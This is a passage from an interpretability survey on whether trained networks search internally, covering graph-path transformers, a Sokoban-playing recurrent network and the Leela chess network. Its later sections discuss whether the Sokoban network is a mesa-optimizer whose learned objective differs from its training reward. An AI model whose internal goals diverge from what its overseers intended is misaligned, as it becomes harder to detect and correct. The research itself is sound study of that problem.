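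The researchers measured the difficulty of a graph by its lookahead, the number of steps a solver has to search from the start to find the goal. Randomly generated graphs usually have a lookahead of 1 or 2, so a network can do well on them without learning to look further. They therefore also created a "balanced" training set in which every lookahead was equally common, with extra edges that made simple shortcuts useless.

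Six-layer networks were trained on 883 million examples with up to 41 vertices. The network trained on random graphs got 93% of answers right at a lookahead of 4 but only 26% at a lookahead of 5. The network trained on balanced graphs got at least 96% right at every lookahead up to 20. A third network, trained only on lookaheads up to 12, got 96% right at 14 but 67% at 16.

To find out how the networks did this, the researchers changed attention weights one at a time and noted which changes affected the answer or later attention operations that the answer depended on. They then altered individual vertices and positions in the input to see what information each important operation used. Finally, they kept only the operations that formed a continuous chain from the input to the answer.

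The chains suggested that the network stores, for each vertex, the set of vertices reachable from it. (The network may instead store the vertices that can reach each vertex, which works equally well.) In each layer, the network takes a vertex's set and adds a copy of the set stored for another vertex at its edge. Suppose a chain of eight edges runs from vertex 0 to vertex 8, and each vertex's set starts with only its direct successor.

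| Merging layers completed | Vertex 0 has just copied from | Set stored for vertex 0 | Reach in edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Vertex 1 | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Vertex 2 | 1 to 4 | 4 |
| 3 | Vertex 4 | 1 to 8 | 8 |

The reach doubles with each layer, so three layers are enough, whereas adding one edge per layer would take seven. The last merge works only because vertex 4 has already built its own set, 5 to 8. All the vertices have to build their sets in parallel, before it is clear which ones the answer needs. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) cites theoretical work suggesting that the number of layers needed to decide whether two vertices are connected grows with the logarithm of the graph's size. This is consistent with the doubling, which would cover a chain of 1,000 edges in ten layers.

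The trained network did not always double its reach. Depending on the lookahead, 69% to 86% of its merges combined the largest sets available. It had more layers than it needed, so training did not push it to do better. Merging explained at least 92% of the test graphs for the network trained on balanced graphs, and at most 5% for an untrained network. The researchers identified the operations by intervening on them, which gives better evidence than a probe could. They acknowledge that the network may also use other methods on some graphs.

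### Where training failed

Saparov and colleagues found that larger graphs were much harder to learn. They trained eight-layer networks on graphs of increasing size, using 14 random starting points for each size. As the maximum graph size approached 50 vertices, almost none of the networks learned the task within 236 million examples. Among networks with 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters, trained on graphs with up to 31 vertices, there was no clear relationship between network size and the amount of training needed.

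The researchers also let networks work through a graph in steps, with one forward pass per step. A network with only three layers could then learn to continue a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before returning to try another. But larger graphs were still harder, and larger networks needed fewer examples but more computation to learn the task.

The researchers concluded that standard training would not teach future transformers to search robustly, but that is a lot to infer from networks of this size. They acknowledged that much larger models, or training that starts with easy graphs, might succeed. Their results do show that a network can have enough layers to run an algorithm and still fail to learn it.

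### Can a network search without scoring anything?

In the example with start 8 and goal 6, the network can choose between 3 and 4 by testing whether the set of vertices reachable from each contains the goal. The set for 3 contains 6 and the set for 4 contains only 1, so only 3 passes. The sets themselves are not scores, but a yes-or-no test counts as an evaluation function, so this would be a search with two candidates. If someone changed the goal to 1, the same test would select 4.

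But the merging doesn't require a goal, since the network could build the same sets if the prompt didn't include one. On this reading, most of the layers prepare a table, and the only search is a single check at the end. It is also uncertain whether the network checks both options. Saparov and colleagues looked for an unbroken chain of merges for the vertices on the correct path, which doesn't show whether the network also tests vertex 4 and rejects it.

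The sets don't represent paths, so whole paths can't be the candidates. Suppose a route forks in two and rejoins ten times in a row. There are 1,024 paths through it but only 31 vertices, so the set for the start has 30 members. The network can establish that the goal is reachable without representing any of these paths separately, so it covers them all without generating them as candidates.

### Climbing a tree from the goal

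An earlier study, *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024), found a network that works in steps but has no options to choose between. The researchers trained a six-layer transformer on trees, which are graphs that branch out from a single root. Each tree had 16 nodes, and the network had to output the path from the root to a given leaf, or endpoint. It solved 99.7% of 15,000 trees it had not seen in training.

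The network outputs one node per forward pass, but each pass takes several steps backwards from the goal. The first layer copies the goal to the position where the network will produce its answer. Each later layer can then look up the edge leading into the current node and copy the node above it, so five such layers can climb five edges. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the output of an attention head with its output on another tree that had the same node at the relevant height. For paths of up to five edges, the network performed almost as well as before.

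Each step depends on the previous result, but every node in a tree has only one node directly above it, so the network never has to choose. Newell and Simon might have called this process a search with a single branch, which is how they described solving their equation. Under the generate-and-evaluate definition it isn't a search, because the network doesn't compare anything.

On longer paths, the network also climbs from several other nodes at the same time, storing the resulting path fragments at positions in the text that it doesn't need for anything else. It then joins these fragments to the path from the goal. When the researchers replaced the stored fragments, predictions didn't change for paths of up to four edges but changed considerably for paths longer than five.

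The network also has a fallback for when climbing is not enough. Its last two layers raise the logits of the current node's children that have children of their own. This makes sense because a leaf that isn't the goal is a dead end. Brinkmann and colleagues call this a heuristic, but it resembles scoring and comparing candidates more closely than the network's main method does.

A network can also take such steps by writing them out. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) considers one-layer transformers that write out the path up a tree from the goal to the root and then reverse it. Each step up the tree takes another forward pass rather than another layer.

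### One pass within a longer search

In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved that a two-layer transformer can efficiently carry out a depth-first search by writing down each vertex it visits. In their construction, one attention head gives every unvisited neighbour of the current vertex a score of about c₁, and another gives a lower score, c₂, to the vertex the search came from. Taking the argmax therefore moves the search to an unvisited neighbour if there is one, and back otherwise.

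Each pass scores and selects moves, but the scores don't measure how promising a move is. An unvisited vertex that leads to the goal gets about the same score as one that doesn't. The search for a path takes many passes, each of which only applies the rule for choosing the next move.

With more layers, the network can look ahead before each move. It tests whether the goal lies within a certain distance of any unvisited neighbour, and prefers a neighbour that passes. For a transformer with k layers, where k is at least 3, the look-ahead distance is

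L = 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³.

This gives 2 steps for three layers, 3 for four, 5 for five, 9 for six and 129 for ten. The distance grows quickly because each extra layer doubles the range of the stored connections, as merging sets does. The test happens within a single pass, so this construction puts a one-shot evaluation inside a longer search. The test gives only a yes or no, and if several neighbours pass the test, the network takes the first in a fixed order, even if another is closer to the goal.

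The exponential result concerns what a transformer with suitable weights can do, not what training will produce. Ma and Sojoudi's proof that training works covers only the two-layer model, which has no extra look-ahead. They fixed the first layer in advance and trained part of the second on relabelled copies of one graph. The trained model's error then approaches zero on every graph with the same number of vertices. Their proofs are therefore compatible with the failures that Saparov and colleagues observed.

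Some searches have to take several steps because the options are hidden at first. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that an agent can learn depth-first search on trees one and two levels deep and then handle deeper ones. The prompt doesn't include the tree, so the agent has to move through it to discover the branches. Parallel processing in the first pass couldn't compare branches the agent hasn't discovered yet.

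If the whole graph is visible, parallel expansion can save many steps. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) analyses transformers that reason in vectors, as Coconut models do. It proves that a two-layer transformer can decide which vertices are reachable in D reasoning steps, where D is the graph's diameter (the longest of the shortest paths between its vertices). The best known result for transformers that reason in written tokens and have a fixed number of layers needs on the order of n² steps for n vertices. In *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), the vector holds the vertices within one edge of the start after the first step and those within two edges after the second. The model therefore adds vertices over several passes without dropping any. It is unclear whether language models trained in this way use this method, given the evidence against a graph search in Coconut.

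### Learning to abandon a path

*Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (Feng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied one-layer transformers that had memorized a graph. Given only a start and a target, the network wrote out a path. The researchers added training examples in which a path used an edge that didn't exist, followed by a special token meaning "abort". They then investigated what controlled this token in networks trained on 300-vertex graphs.

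| Intervention after an invalid step | Average probability of aborting |
|---|---|
| None | 98.7% |
| Block attention to the previous vertex | 0.8% |
| Replace the previous vertex so that the step is valid | 0.1% |
| Remove the output of the feedforward network | 0.0% |

The network apparently uses attention to retrieve the previous vertex and then its feedforward network to check whether an edge leads from there to the current vertex. The check takes one pass and evaluates a step the network has already written. The network learned from its training examples to recognize illegal steps, not legal steps that lead to a dead end, so aborting differs from giving up an unpromising branch.

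When the network aborts, an external program discards the path and runs the network again from the original prompt. For the largest networks, this raised the share of valid paths to between 98.9% and 99.7%, depending on graph size, compared with 95.0% to 98.3% for networks without abort training. In mazes, the share of returned paths that crossed a wall fell from 22.5% to 13.7%, but between 20% and 23% still ended in the wrong place, an error the abort token does not detect.

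A failed attempt has no influence on the next one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the checks are perfect, the chance of success within K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.9, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is 99.9%. The network and the program together generate paths, test them and keep one that passes. The process has many steps, but the test result for one path doesn't affect which path is generated next.

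A backtracking search does use this information, because it keeps most of a partial solution and changes only a recent choice. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on records of such searches, including puzzles in which neighbouring vertices must have different colours. The decision to continue or go back should depend only on the current partial solution, not on how the search reached it. But standard transformers sometimes made different decisions about the same partial solution depending on its history, so they were in effect evaluating the candidate and its history together. The researchers fixed this by preventing the network from attending to earlier decisions.

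This network didn't perform the whole search either. External software worked out the consequences of each choice and revealed any contradictions, and the network had to recognize them and backtrack. Phua and colleagues did not try to train it to recognize dead ends before a contradiction appeared, which they consider harder because it requires look-ahead.

### Does the order matter?

The best reason to require steps is that they can make a search much more powerful. When Wirth's program rejects a partial board, it rules out every complete board that begins the same way. One-shot scoring, like Demski's filter, can only consider the options on its original list.

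Parallel hardware doesn't remove this limitation. A hundred yes-or-no choices have about 10³⁰ combinations, so 100 billion processors sharing the work would each have to check more than 10¹⁹. A network can't hold that many separate candidates in its activations. It has to use earlier results to decide which candidates to consider, or represent many of them together, as the merged sets do.

It would be odd if a program stopped searching when it was moved to a computer with more processors. A single processor can carry out a parallel program's operations one at a time and get the same result, so a definition based on the order of events would depend on the hardware. It makes more sense to ask whether later candidates depend on earlier evaluations, because this is a property of the algorithm.

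But requiring such dependence would exclude too much. The route program compares its three routes without using one total to decide which route to consider next. DENDRAL's generator lists every remaining structure, however badly the earlier ones fit the data. Feng and colleagues' restarts would not count either. All of these generate candidates and test them, so the generate-and-evaluate definition should allow one-shot scoring. It must then exclude ordinary classifiers another way, for example by requiring the same machinery to evaluate every candidate.

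Dependence between rounds is still worth looking for, because it limits what a network can do in one pass. Each round that uses the result of the previous one needs at least one more layer, unless the network is recurrent, as some Sokoban networks are. Researchers can test for dependence by changing an early evaluation and checking which candidates the network represents afterwards. In A*, a different estimate of the distance to the goal can make the program explore different positions. In the network that merges sets, changing the goal should change the answer but not the sets.

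## Does a network trained to solve Sokoban puzzles search?

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small walled grid onto marked squares called targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong move can make a level impossible to finish. Most of this research uses the same collection of levels, which have four boxes, four targets and at most eight by eight squares to move in. Moving each box to the nearest target often blocks a later box, so the game is a popular benchmark for planning programs.

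MCTSnet, which Guez and colleagues tested on Sokoban, had the steps of a tree search built into it. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train a network on the same game without giving it a planner or a simulator. The network, called a DRC ("deep repeating ConvLSTM"), has three layers that run three times for every move, so it can do nine layers of computation before it acts. It is recurrent, so it also carries activations over from one move to the next. In training, it earned 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing a level, and it lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

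This network became the main test case for learned search because it behaves as if it plans. It solves more levels if experimenters show it the opening position several times before letting it move. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a new copy and found that six of these "thinking steps" raised its success rate by 4.7%. They also found that the network gets extra computation at the start of some levels by walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step loses points. Six thinking steps eliminated about 75% of these early circles. The network is also convenient to study because it has only about 1.3 million parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as the smallest GPT-2.

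*Pacing outside the box*, a 2024 post about this work, already called the network a mesa-optimizer. A commenter asked for evidence that it used the extra time to search. It might instead be extracting more complex features from the position, as a network with more layers would. Behaviour alone can't show which it does, because both kinds of network would improve with extra time.

Before the new copy existed, Adrià Garriga-Alonso guessed in *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks* that the network would contain candidate plans "with evaluations of how good they are", and that probes could detect both. He hoped to find them, and later co-authored all the studies of the new copy's internals described below.

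### Reading a plan from the activations

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own DRC and looked for plans in it. They define an agent as planning if it forms plans that influence its actions and evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences.

One kind of probe predicts, for each square of the level, the direction from which the player will next step onto it. A second kind predicts the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Both can also predict "never". A probe's only input is the 32 activations that one layer keeps for that square, and it has only 160 parameters, so it has little capacity to compute a route itself. Probes that received the level instead of the activations did far worse.

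When the predictions are drawn as arrows on the grid, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop over the first few steps of a level. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, several at a time. This resembles bidirectional search, in which a program explores from both the start and the goal until the two explorations meet. Sometimes a longer route replaced an initial direct route that was blocked. Sometimes the plan changed which box would go to which target. When the researchers held the player still for five steps, the decoded plan steadily got better at predicting what the player later did.

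The evidence that the network evaluates plans comes from examples like these, and it doesn't establish that the network compares alternatives. Each probe outputs only one prediction per square. If the network represented both "push down" and "push right" at the same square, the probe would output only the stronger one. An apparent series of improving plans could therefore be a single plan that the network is revising.

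The evidence that the network uses its plan is much stronger. Bush and colleagues designed two types of level with a short route and a long one. The routes were for the player in one type and for a box in the other. They made 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. Without intervention, the network takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and a vector for the correct direction to those at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the player then solved the level by the long route.

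| Route changed | Success with the probe's vectors, by layer | Success with random vectors, by layer |
|---|---|---|
| Player's route | 90.1% to 98.8% | 27.8% to 33.7% |
| Box's route | 56.2% to 80.6% | 4.1% to 31.5% |

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested teams of AI agents by giving them a trained network and asking whether it forms internal plans. The agents had no internet access and were not given the findings of Bush and colleagues. On average, their reports recovered 75.8% of the 11 parts into which Du and Chung had divided those findings. They did not recover the finding that the network plans from both ends. The paper reports no new result about Sokoban, and it isn't quite an independent replication, because Chung co-authored the original study and the agents' language models may have encountered that study in training.

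Taufeeque and colleagues had meanwhile found a similar plan in their own copy of the network, and asked whether the network chooses it from several. Their definition of search is nearly the same as the generate-and-evaluate definition, with complete or partial plans as the candidates. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense. They found no sign of several plans at once, and a probe they trained to find a plan's value was unsuccessful. The thinking time a level needed also did not correlate with the number of positions A* explored to solve it.

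### How routes grow and compete

In *Interpreting learned search* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues studied the same network's weights as well as its activations and came to a different view of it.

Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square. Taking the number in the same position from every square gives a grid the same shape as the level, called a channel. The researchers inspected all 96 channels in the three layers and classed 59 as path channels, which store future moves. Of these, 20 store pushes in one direction, 10 store the player's steps in one direction, and 29 combine several directions. A high number at a square in a "box right" channel means the network plans to push a box right from that square. A route is a chain of such squares, each pointing to the next.

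Sometimes two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, so some of the path channels are long-term. These channels store the later push, perhaps 10 to 50 steps ahead, and the network copies it into a short-term channel once the first box has crossed.

The network builds its routes with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies identically at every square. The first kernels detect boxes, targets and the player, and mark a few squares next to them. These marks run forward from a box in the direction of a push, and backward from a target through squares from which a push would bring a box closer to the target.

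Other kernels then extend these segments. They cover three by three squares, so each application can lengthen a route by one square. One set continues a route in a straight line, and a weaker set makes it turn, so routes tend to go straight until a wall or target stops them. Walls and targets do this by adding negative values to the path channels at their squares.

The network abandons blocked routes using the same kernels, which spread negative values as well as positive ones. Taufeeque and colleagues illustrate this with a level of 20 by 20 squares. A route growing backward from the target reached a junction, went straight on, turned a corner and hit a wall. The activation at the wall became negative, and negative values spread back along the route towards the junction. The first route weakened, and another grew from the junction until it met the route coming from the box. When the researchers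 forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network drew a route straight through the wall instead of backing up.

They repeated this test on 512 levels, using cases where part of a route had suddenly lost more than half its strength next to a square with a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because negative values in those channels also serve other purposes, such as choosing between routes.

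The network chooses a direction at each square through what the researchers call winner-takes-all, in which the short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another. In an invented example, "down" has a strength of 0.6 at a box's square and "right" has 0.5. At every update, each direction's new strength is 1.5 times its old strength minus the other's old strength, kept between 0 and 1.

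| Updates | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

Even a candidate with a small lead soon suppresses its rival completely, so the result approximates an argmax even though no step looks up the highest number. To test this in the real network, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes for a box, down then right and right then down. Both routes appeared at first with similar strengths, but within two steps of play, "down" had suppressed "right". When the researchers set the weights connecting the two sets of channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

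The box channels pass the winning route to the channels for the player's steps. Another group of channels picks out the step at the player's current square, and another copies it across the whole grid. The last part of the network reads the move from these copies.

### Testing the explanation

If the path channels store the plan, the network should depend on the information they carry over from earlier moves. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the activations in a group of channels at each move with those the network would compute from the previous position alone, starting from a blank state. The channels could still do short calculations but could not build on earlier ones.

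| Channels reset | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

The last row compares equal numbers of channels, because resetting 59 channels might do more damage than resetting 37 regardless of what they contain. Resetting path channels still did about four times as much damage. The other channels matter too. The researchers could not interpret 21 of them, and some of the unexplained activity seems to matter more on difficult levels.

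The researchers also tried to change the player's next move by editing channels according to their labels. They measured how often this worked over 10,000 moves.

| Channels edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next move, copied across the grid | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and player routes | 88.1% |
| Box routes only | 86.3% |
| Player routes only | 53.2% |

The first two rows confirm the labels but provide little evidence about search, since these channels come just before the output. The result for box routes is more informative, because the network computes its next move from the plan stored in those channels. The researchers suggest that the score for player routes is low because those channels matter only when the player is not pushing a box, and the test also included cases where the player was pushing one.

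The explanation also predicts where the network will fail. On grids much larger than those used in training, activations fade as routes get longer, and the two ends may never meet. The original network could solve simple zigzag levels only up to 15 by 15 squares. When the researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain the routes by 1.2, it solved zigzags up to 25 by 25. Multiplying by 1.4 on a different, larger level made the activations chaotic and left the network stuck in a loop.

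The algorithm seems to recur across training runs. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, also developed path channels and kernels that extend routes, and most showed clear mutual inhibition. But all five networks had the same design and played the same game.

### Candidates, scores and selection

Under the generate-and-evaluate definition, the candidates in this network are route segments, their scores are their activation strengths, and mutual inhibition is the selection step. The segments are partial solutions, as are the candidates in A*. In the level with two equal routes, the network represented the losing route at the same time as the winning one, in different channels, as one would expect of a rejected candidate. The network also uses the results of earlier evaluations to select what to explore next. It tried the second route from the junction because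 the first had failed, and it no longer tried the second when the researchers hid that failure.

These results resolve the commenter's question about feature extraction. The network extracts features in a sense, since every step is a convolution, but the features are possible routes, some of which grow while others disappear.

The network fits the scoring part of the definition less well. Unlike the route program, it uses the same number to represent both whether a push is part of a route and how strongly the network favours it. Lowering a route's score therefore also gradually erases the route, so researchers can't easily change the score alone. This may help explain why the earlier attempt to find a separate representation of value failed.

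It is also unclear what the strength of a route measures. Taufeeque and colleagues made a level in which a box could reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7. They started the network with both routes drawn in its activations, except for the last two squares of each. Both routes reached the target, but the longer one arrived with a higher activation and won. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, the short one won. So the network was not comparing total lengths. It seems to favour whichever route connects first or most strongly, and it usually ends up with short routes because they take less time to grow. The race between two signals involves the same kind of built-in preference.

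The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but according to Taufeeque and colleagues, the path channels do not represent this penalty. The network has a separate output that estimates future reward, which the training procedure needed. The researchers think the network probably computes this estimate by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, the estimate is derived from the plan and is not used to choose it.

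The network also uses only partly shared machinery to process different routes. It applies the same kernels at every square, so it treats two routes in different parts of the level the same way, but each direction has its own channels and weights. In the level with two equal routes, "down" won over "right" because its channels reinforce themselves slightly more, which has nothing to do with the quality of the route.

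The largest mismatch is that the researchers found no step in which the DRC ranks one complete solution against another. When A* solves Sokoban, each candidate is a position of the entire board, with all four boxes. The DRC has no single representation of the whole board. It plans a route for each box separately, choosing between directions at each square. A good route for one box can block the next, and the network solves many levels where this matters, so something must coordinate the boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Small changes to a level, such as moving the player by one square, also sometimes change its plan for no apparent reason.

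The DRC searches, because it chooses the best of several route segments, and segments can be candidates. The 2024 conclusion that it does not choose the best of several plans was therefore wrong for segments, though it may still be right for complete solutions.

### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and conclude that the DRC settles whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They use "agentic" to exclude networks that merely fit a formula to data internally. They say they can point to both the DRC's planning process and its learned value function. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they more cautiously describe the latter as "sort of a value function", but still present the network as a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer.

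The 2019 definition of an optimizer also requires an explicitly represented objective function. The DRC's objective might be something like "connect every box to a target by a route that isn't blocked", but no separate part of the network applies this rule to finished routes. The rule results from the kernels that start routes at boxes and targets, the kernels that extend them, and the negative values at walls. These parts also generate the routes, so removing the parts that score routes would remove the routes too.

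This could count as an explicit objective on a generous reading of "explicitly represented", since researchers have located the mechanism and shown that changing it changes the choice. But if the clause requires an objective that is separable from the process that generates options, as in the route program, the DRC does not meet it. So the claim that the DRC is a mesa-optimizer is less secure than the claim that it searches.

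Taufeeque and colleagues also treat the missing step cost as a harmless example of a learned objective that differs from the training reward. But although the network's scores differ from the reward, its behaviour mostly agrees with it, because the way its kernels work usually leads it to take short routes. In the case where it preferred the longer route, the experimenters had set the starting activations by hand.

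They hope that if language models search internally, researchers can find, check and correct the models' goals. In the DRC, correcting a goal would be harder than finding it. To strengthen the network's preference for short routes, researchers couldn't just increase a penalty on steps in its value function, because that preference is in the kernels that build the routes.

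## Does a chess network that looks ahead compare lines of play?

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the tree search uses both to decide which positions to explore. The program as a whole clearly searches, so researchers switch off the tree search to find out whether the network also searches by itself. The network then gives every legal move a probability in a single forward pass. When the most probable move is played each time, the network reaches a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

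The network learned to predict how often a tree search, run with an earlier network, tried each move in a position. This training encouraged it to predict what a search would find, but it could do so without learning to search.

The network is a transformer with 15 layers that treats the 64 squares of the board like the tokens of a text, with one vector per square. Its output layers score a move by combining the vectors of only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on, called the target square.

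### Evidence of look-ahead

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, guessed that the network also stores information about future moves on those moves' target squares. In one example, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Chess players call such a sequence a line. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third.

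They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move, and removed those that a smaller Leela network could solve or that the full network could not. This left 22,500 puzzles, so their results are about difficult tactical positions in which the network succeeds. Many of these positions involve sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker in the other 17%.

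For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the position, such as removing a pawn, that greatly affected the network's choice of move but hardly affected the smaller network's. They patched activations from the changed position into the original one, one square and one layer at a time. They measured the effect on the correct move's log odds, which for a move with probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the first move's target square and the square they had changed, lowered them by only 0.55 on average.

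The network also has to get this information to the first move's target square, where it can affect the score. One attention head in layer 12, one of several attention units that work side by side in that layer, often does this. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Zeroing the weight from the third move's target square to the first move's target square lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. This had a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 weights together.

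Other heads, such as rook heads, connect squares that a particular type of piece can move between. In puzzles with lines longer than three moves, the researchers stopped heads of the matching type from carrying information out of the third move's target square. In the example, this would prevent the rook heads from passing on what a rook on h4 attacks. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles.

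A probe given the first move's target square identified the third move's target square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

The probe and the patching show that the network represents a future move and uses it, which meets part of the definition of a candidate. The experiment with piece-movement heads comes closest to evidence of evaluation, because it suggests that the network computes what a future move would achieve. None of these results shows that the network compares lines, because they all concern the line it goes on to choose. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they describe as "what one might call *search*".

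### Two lines in one position

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied longer lines and looked for alternative ones. Patching the fifth move's target square affected the first move's score in most types of puzzle. Patching the seventh move's target square had only a small effect, and a probe could identify that square only slightly better than in a network with random weights.

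To look for alternatives, Cruz needed positions in which the network's output favored two lines of play. The network had to give the first move of each line a probability of at least 30%, and each of the next two moves at least 70%. The first and third moves of the two lines also had to land on four different squares. Only about 600 of more than four million puzzles met these and some further conditions.

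For two lines, A and B, patching the target square of B's first move made the network more likely to choose A. Patching the square of B's third move often had the same effect, and the same was true with A and B reversed. The head in layer 12 seemed to carry information back along each line separately.

This is good evidence that the network can represent a line it does not choose, and that it uses information from later in that line. But it doesn't show that the network compares the two lines before the output. The softmax makes the probabilities add up to 100%, so anything that lowers one move's probability raises the others. Suppose A and B are the only moves and both have a logit of 2, so each gets 50%. If patching lowers B's logit to 1, A's probability rises to 73% even though A's logit is unchanged. To find an earlier comparison, researchers would have to show that weakening line B changes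 A's logit.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found little sign of an earlier comparison in a newer Leela network. They approximated its layers with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and measured how much each feature affected a move's probability. They compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves. On average, the two sets shared 7.05% of their combined features, compared with 0.17% for randomly chosen features. The overlap between the two moves' features fell to 1.63% in positions where the network clearly preferred one move. In those positions, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67.1% on average, but those for the other move by only 1.8%.

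In the Sokoban network, candidate routes suppress each other directly. If Leela's candidate moves did the same, there would probably be more influence between the two sets, although an average could hide a few strong connections. The results are consistent with Leela scoring its moves mostly in parallel and comparing them only at the end.

Unlike the cat, dog and bird classifier, Leela has output layers that apply the same calculation to every pair of squares, with an extra step for pawns that promote. But a network that scored moves by simple heuristics could have the same output layers. Leela is a better candidate for search because information about future moves contributes to its scores.

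A position studied by Lin and colleagues shows that these scores can be far from a comparison of outcomes. White can checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture and 26.1% for a different queen move. A program that tried each move on an internal board would have found the checkmate and chosen it. When the researchers removed a white pawn that had nothing to do with the checkmate, the probability of the checkmating move rose to 91.7%. They traced the original low probability to features concerned with defence.

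### When the better line loses

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many similar failures in the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They used the logit lens, which shows what move the network would choose if the later layers added nothing. In some puzzles, the correct move was the network's top choice at an intermediate layer but not at the final layer. They call these forgotten puzzles and, using selection rules like those of the 2024 study, found 8,648 of them. In 87.3% of them the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network preferred a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check.

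They first checked whether look-ahead had failed in these puzzles by repeating the earlier tests, which gave similar results with somewhat smaller effects. The probe reached 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In one puzzle with a checkmate on the third move, removing the single attention weight in layer 12 reduced the correct move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

These tests don't show whether look-ahead made the correct move the favourite at an intermediate layer. A simple preference for checks might have done so instead. The researchers therefore took 2,068 puzzles in which the correct move still led at the second-to-last layer and patching had shown look-ahead to be present. When they removed the one attention weight, the correct move lost its lead in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they removed all the other weights in that head. When they also removed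 a similar weight in another head, it lost its lead in 44.4%. The researchers consider these lower bounds, because the information can also take other paths. So the correct move's lead depended on look-ahead in a substantial share of these puzzles, but the experiment doesn't show whether it did in the rest.

The network's last layers increasingly favour safe play. When the researchers shifted the activations at layer 13 to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's choice of move, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. They conclude that learned preferences for safety override solutions the network has already computed. The intervention's success is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network also solved 34.4% of those that the original network had not solved at any layer. Many puzzles reward sacrifices, so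 shifting the network towards riskier play can help even when it has not already computed a solution.

When the network computes a better line but plays something else, whether its selection step has failed depends on which score that step is supposed to use. If the score is how well each line turns out, the network often fails to choose by it. But researchers have not found a separate score of this kind for each line. The scores they can identify are the final logits, which combine look-ahead with general preferences such as caution, and the network always plays the move with the highest logit. If these are the scores, selection works and the evaluation is at fault. Look-ahead still affects the evaluation, since removing it lowers the correct move's final probability, but other factors outweigh it.

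Researchers obtain the intermediate favourites by cutting off the later layers. The network itself produces only one set of scores, at the end, so these favourites are also not choices that it makes and then reverses. The last layer usually improves the scores. The correct move was the favourite at the second-to-last layer in only 76.7% of the puzzles that the full network solves.

The network also outputs an estimate of the chance of winning, which shows what comparing outcomes could add. Sandmann and colleagues recorded this estimate before the first move and again, in a separate forward pass, after the correct move.

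| Puzzles | Estimated chance of winning before the move | After the correct move |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 88.6% |

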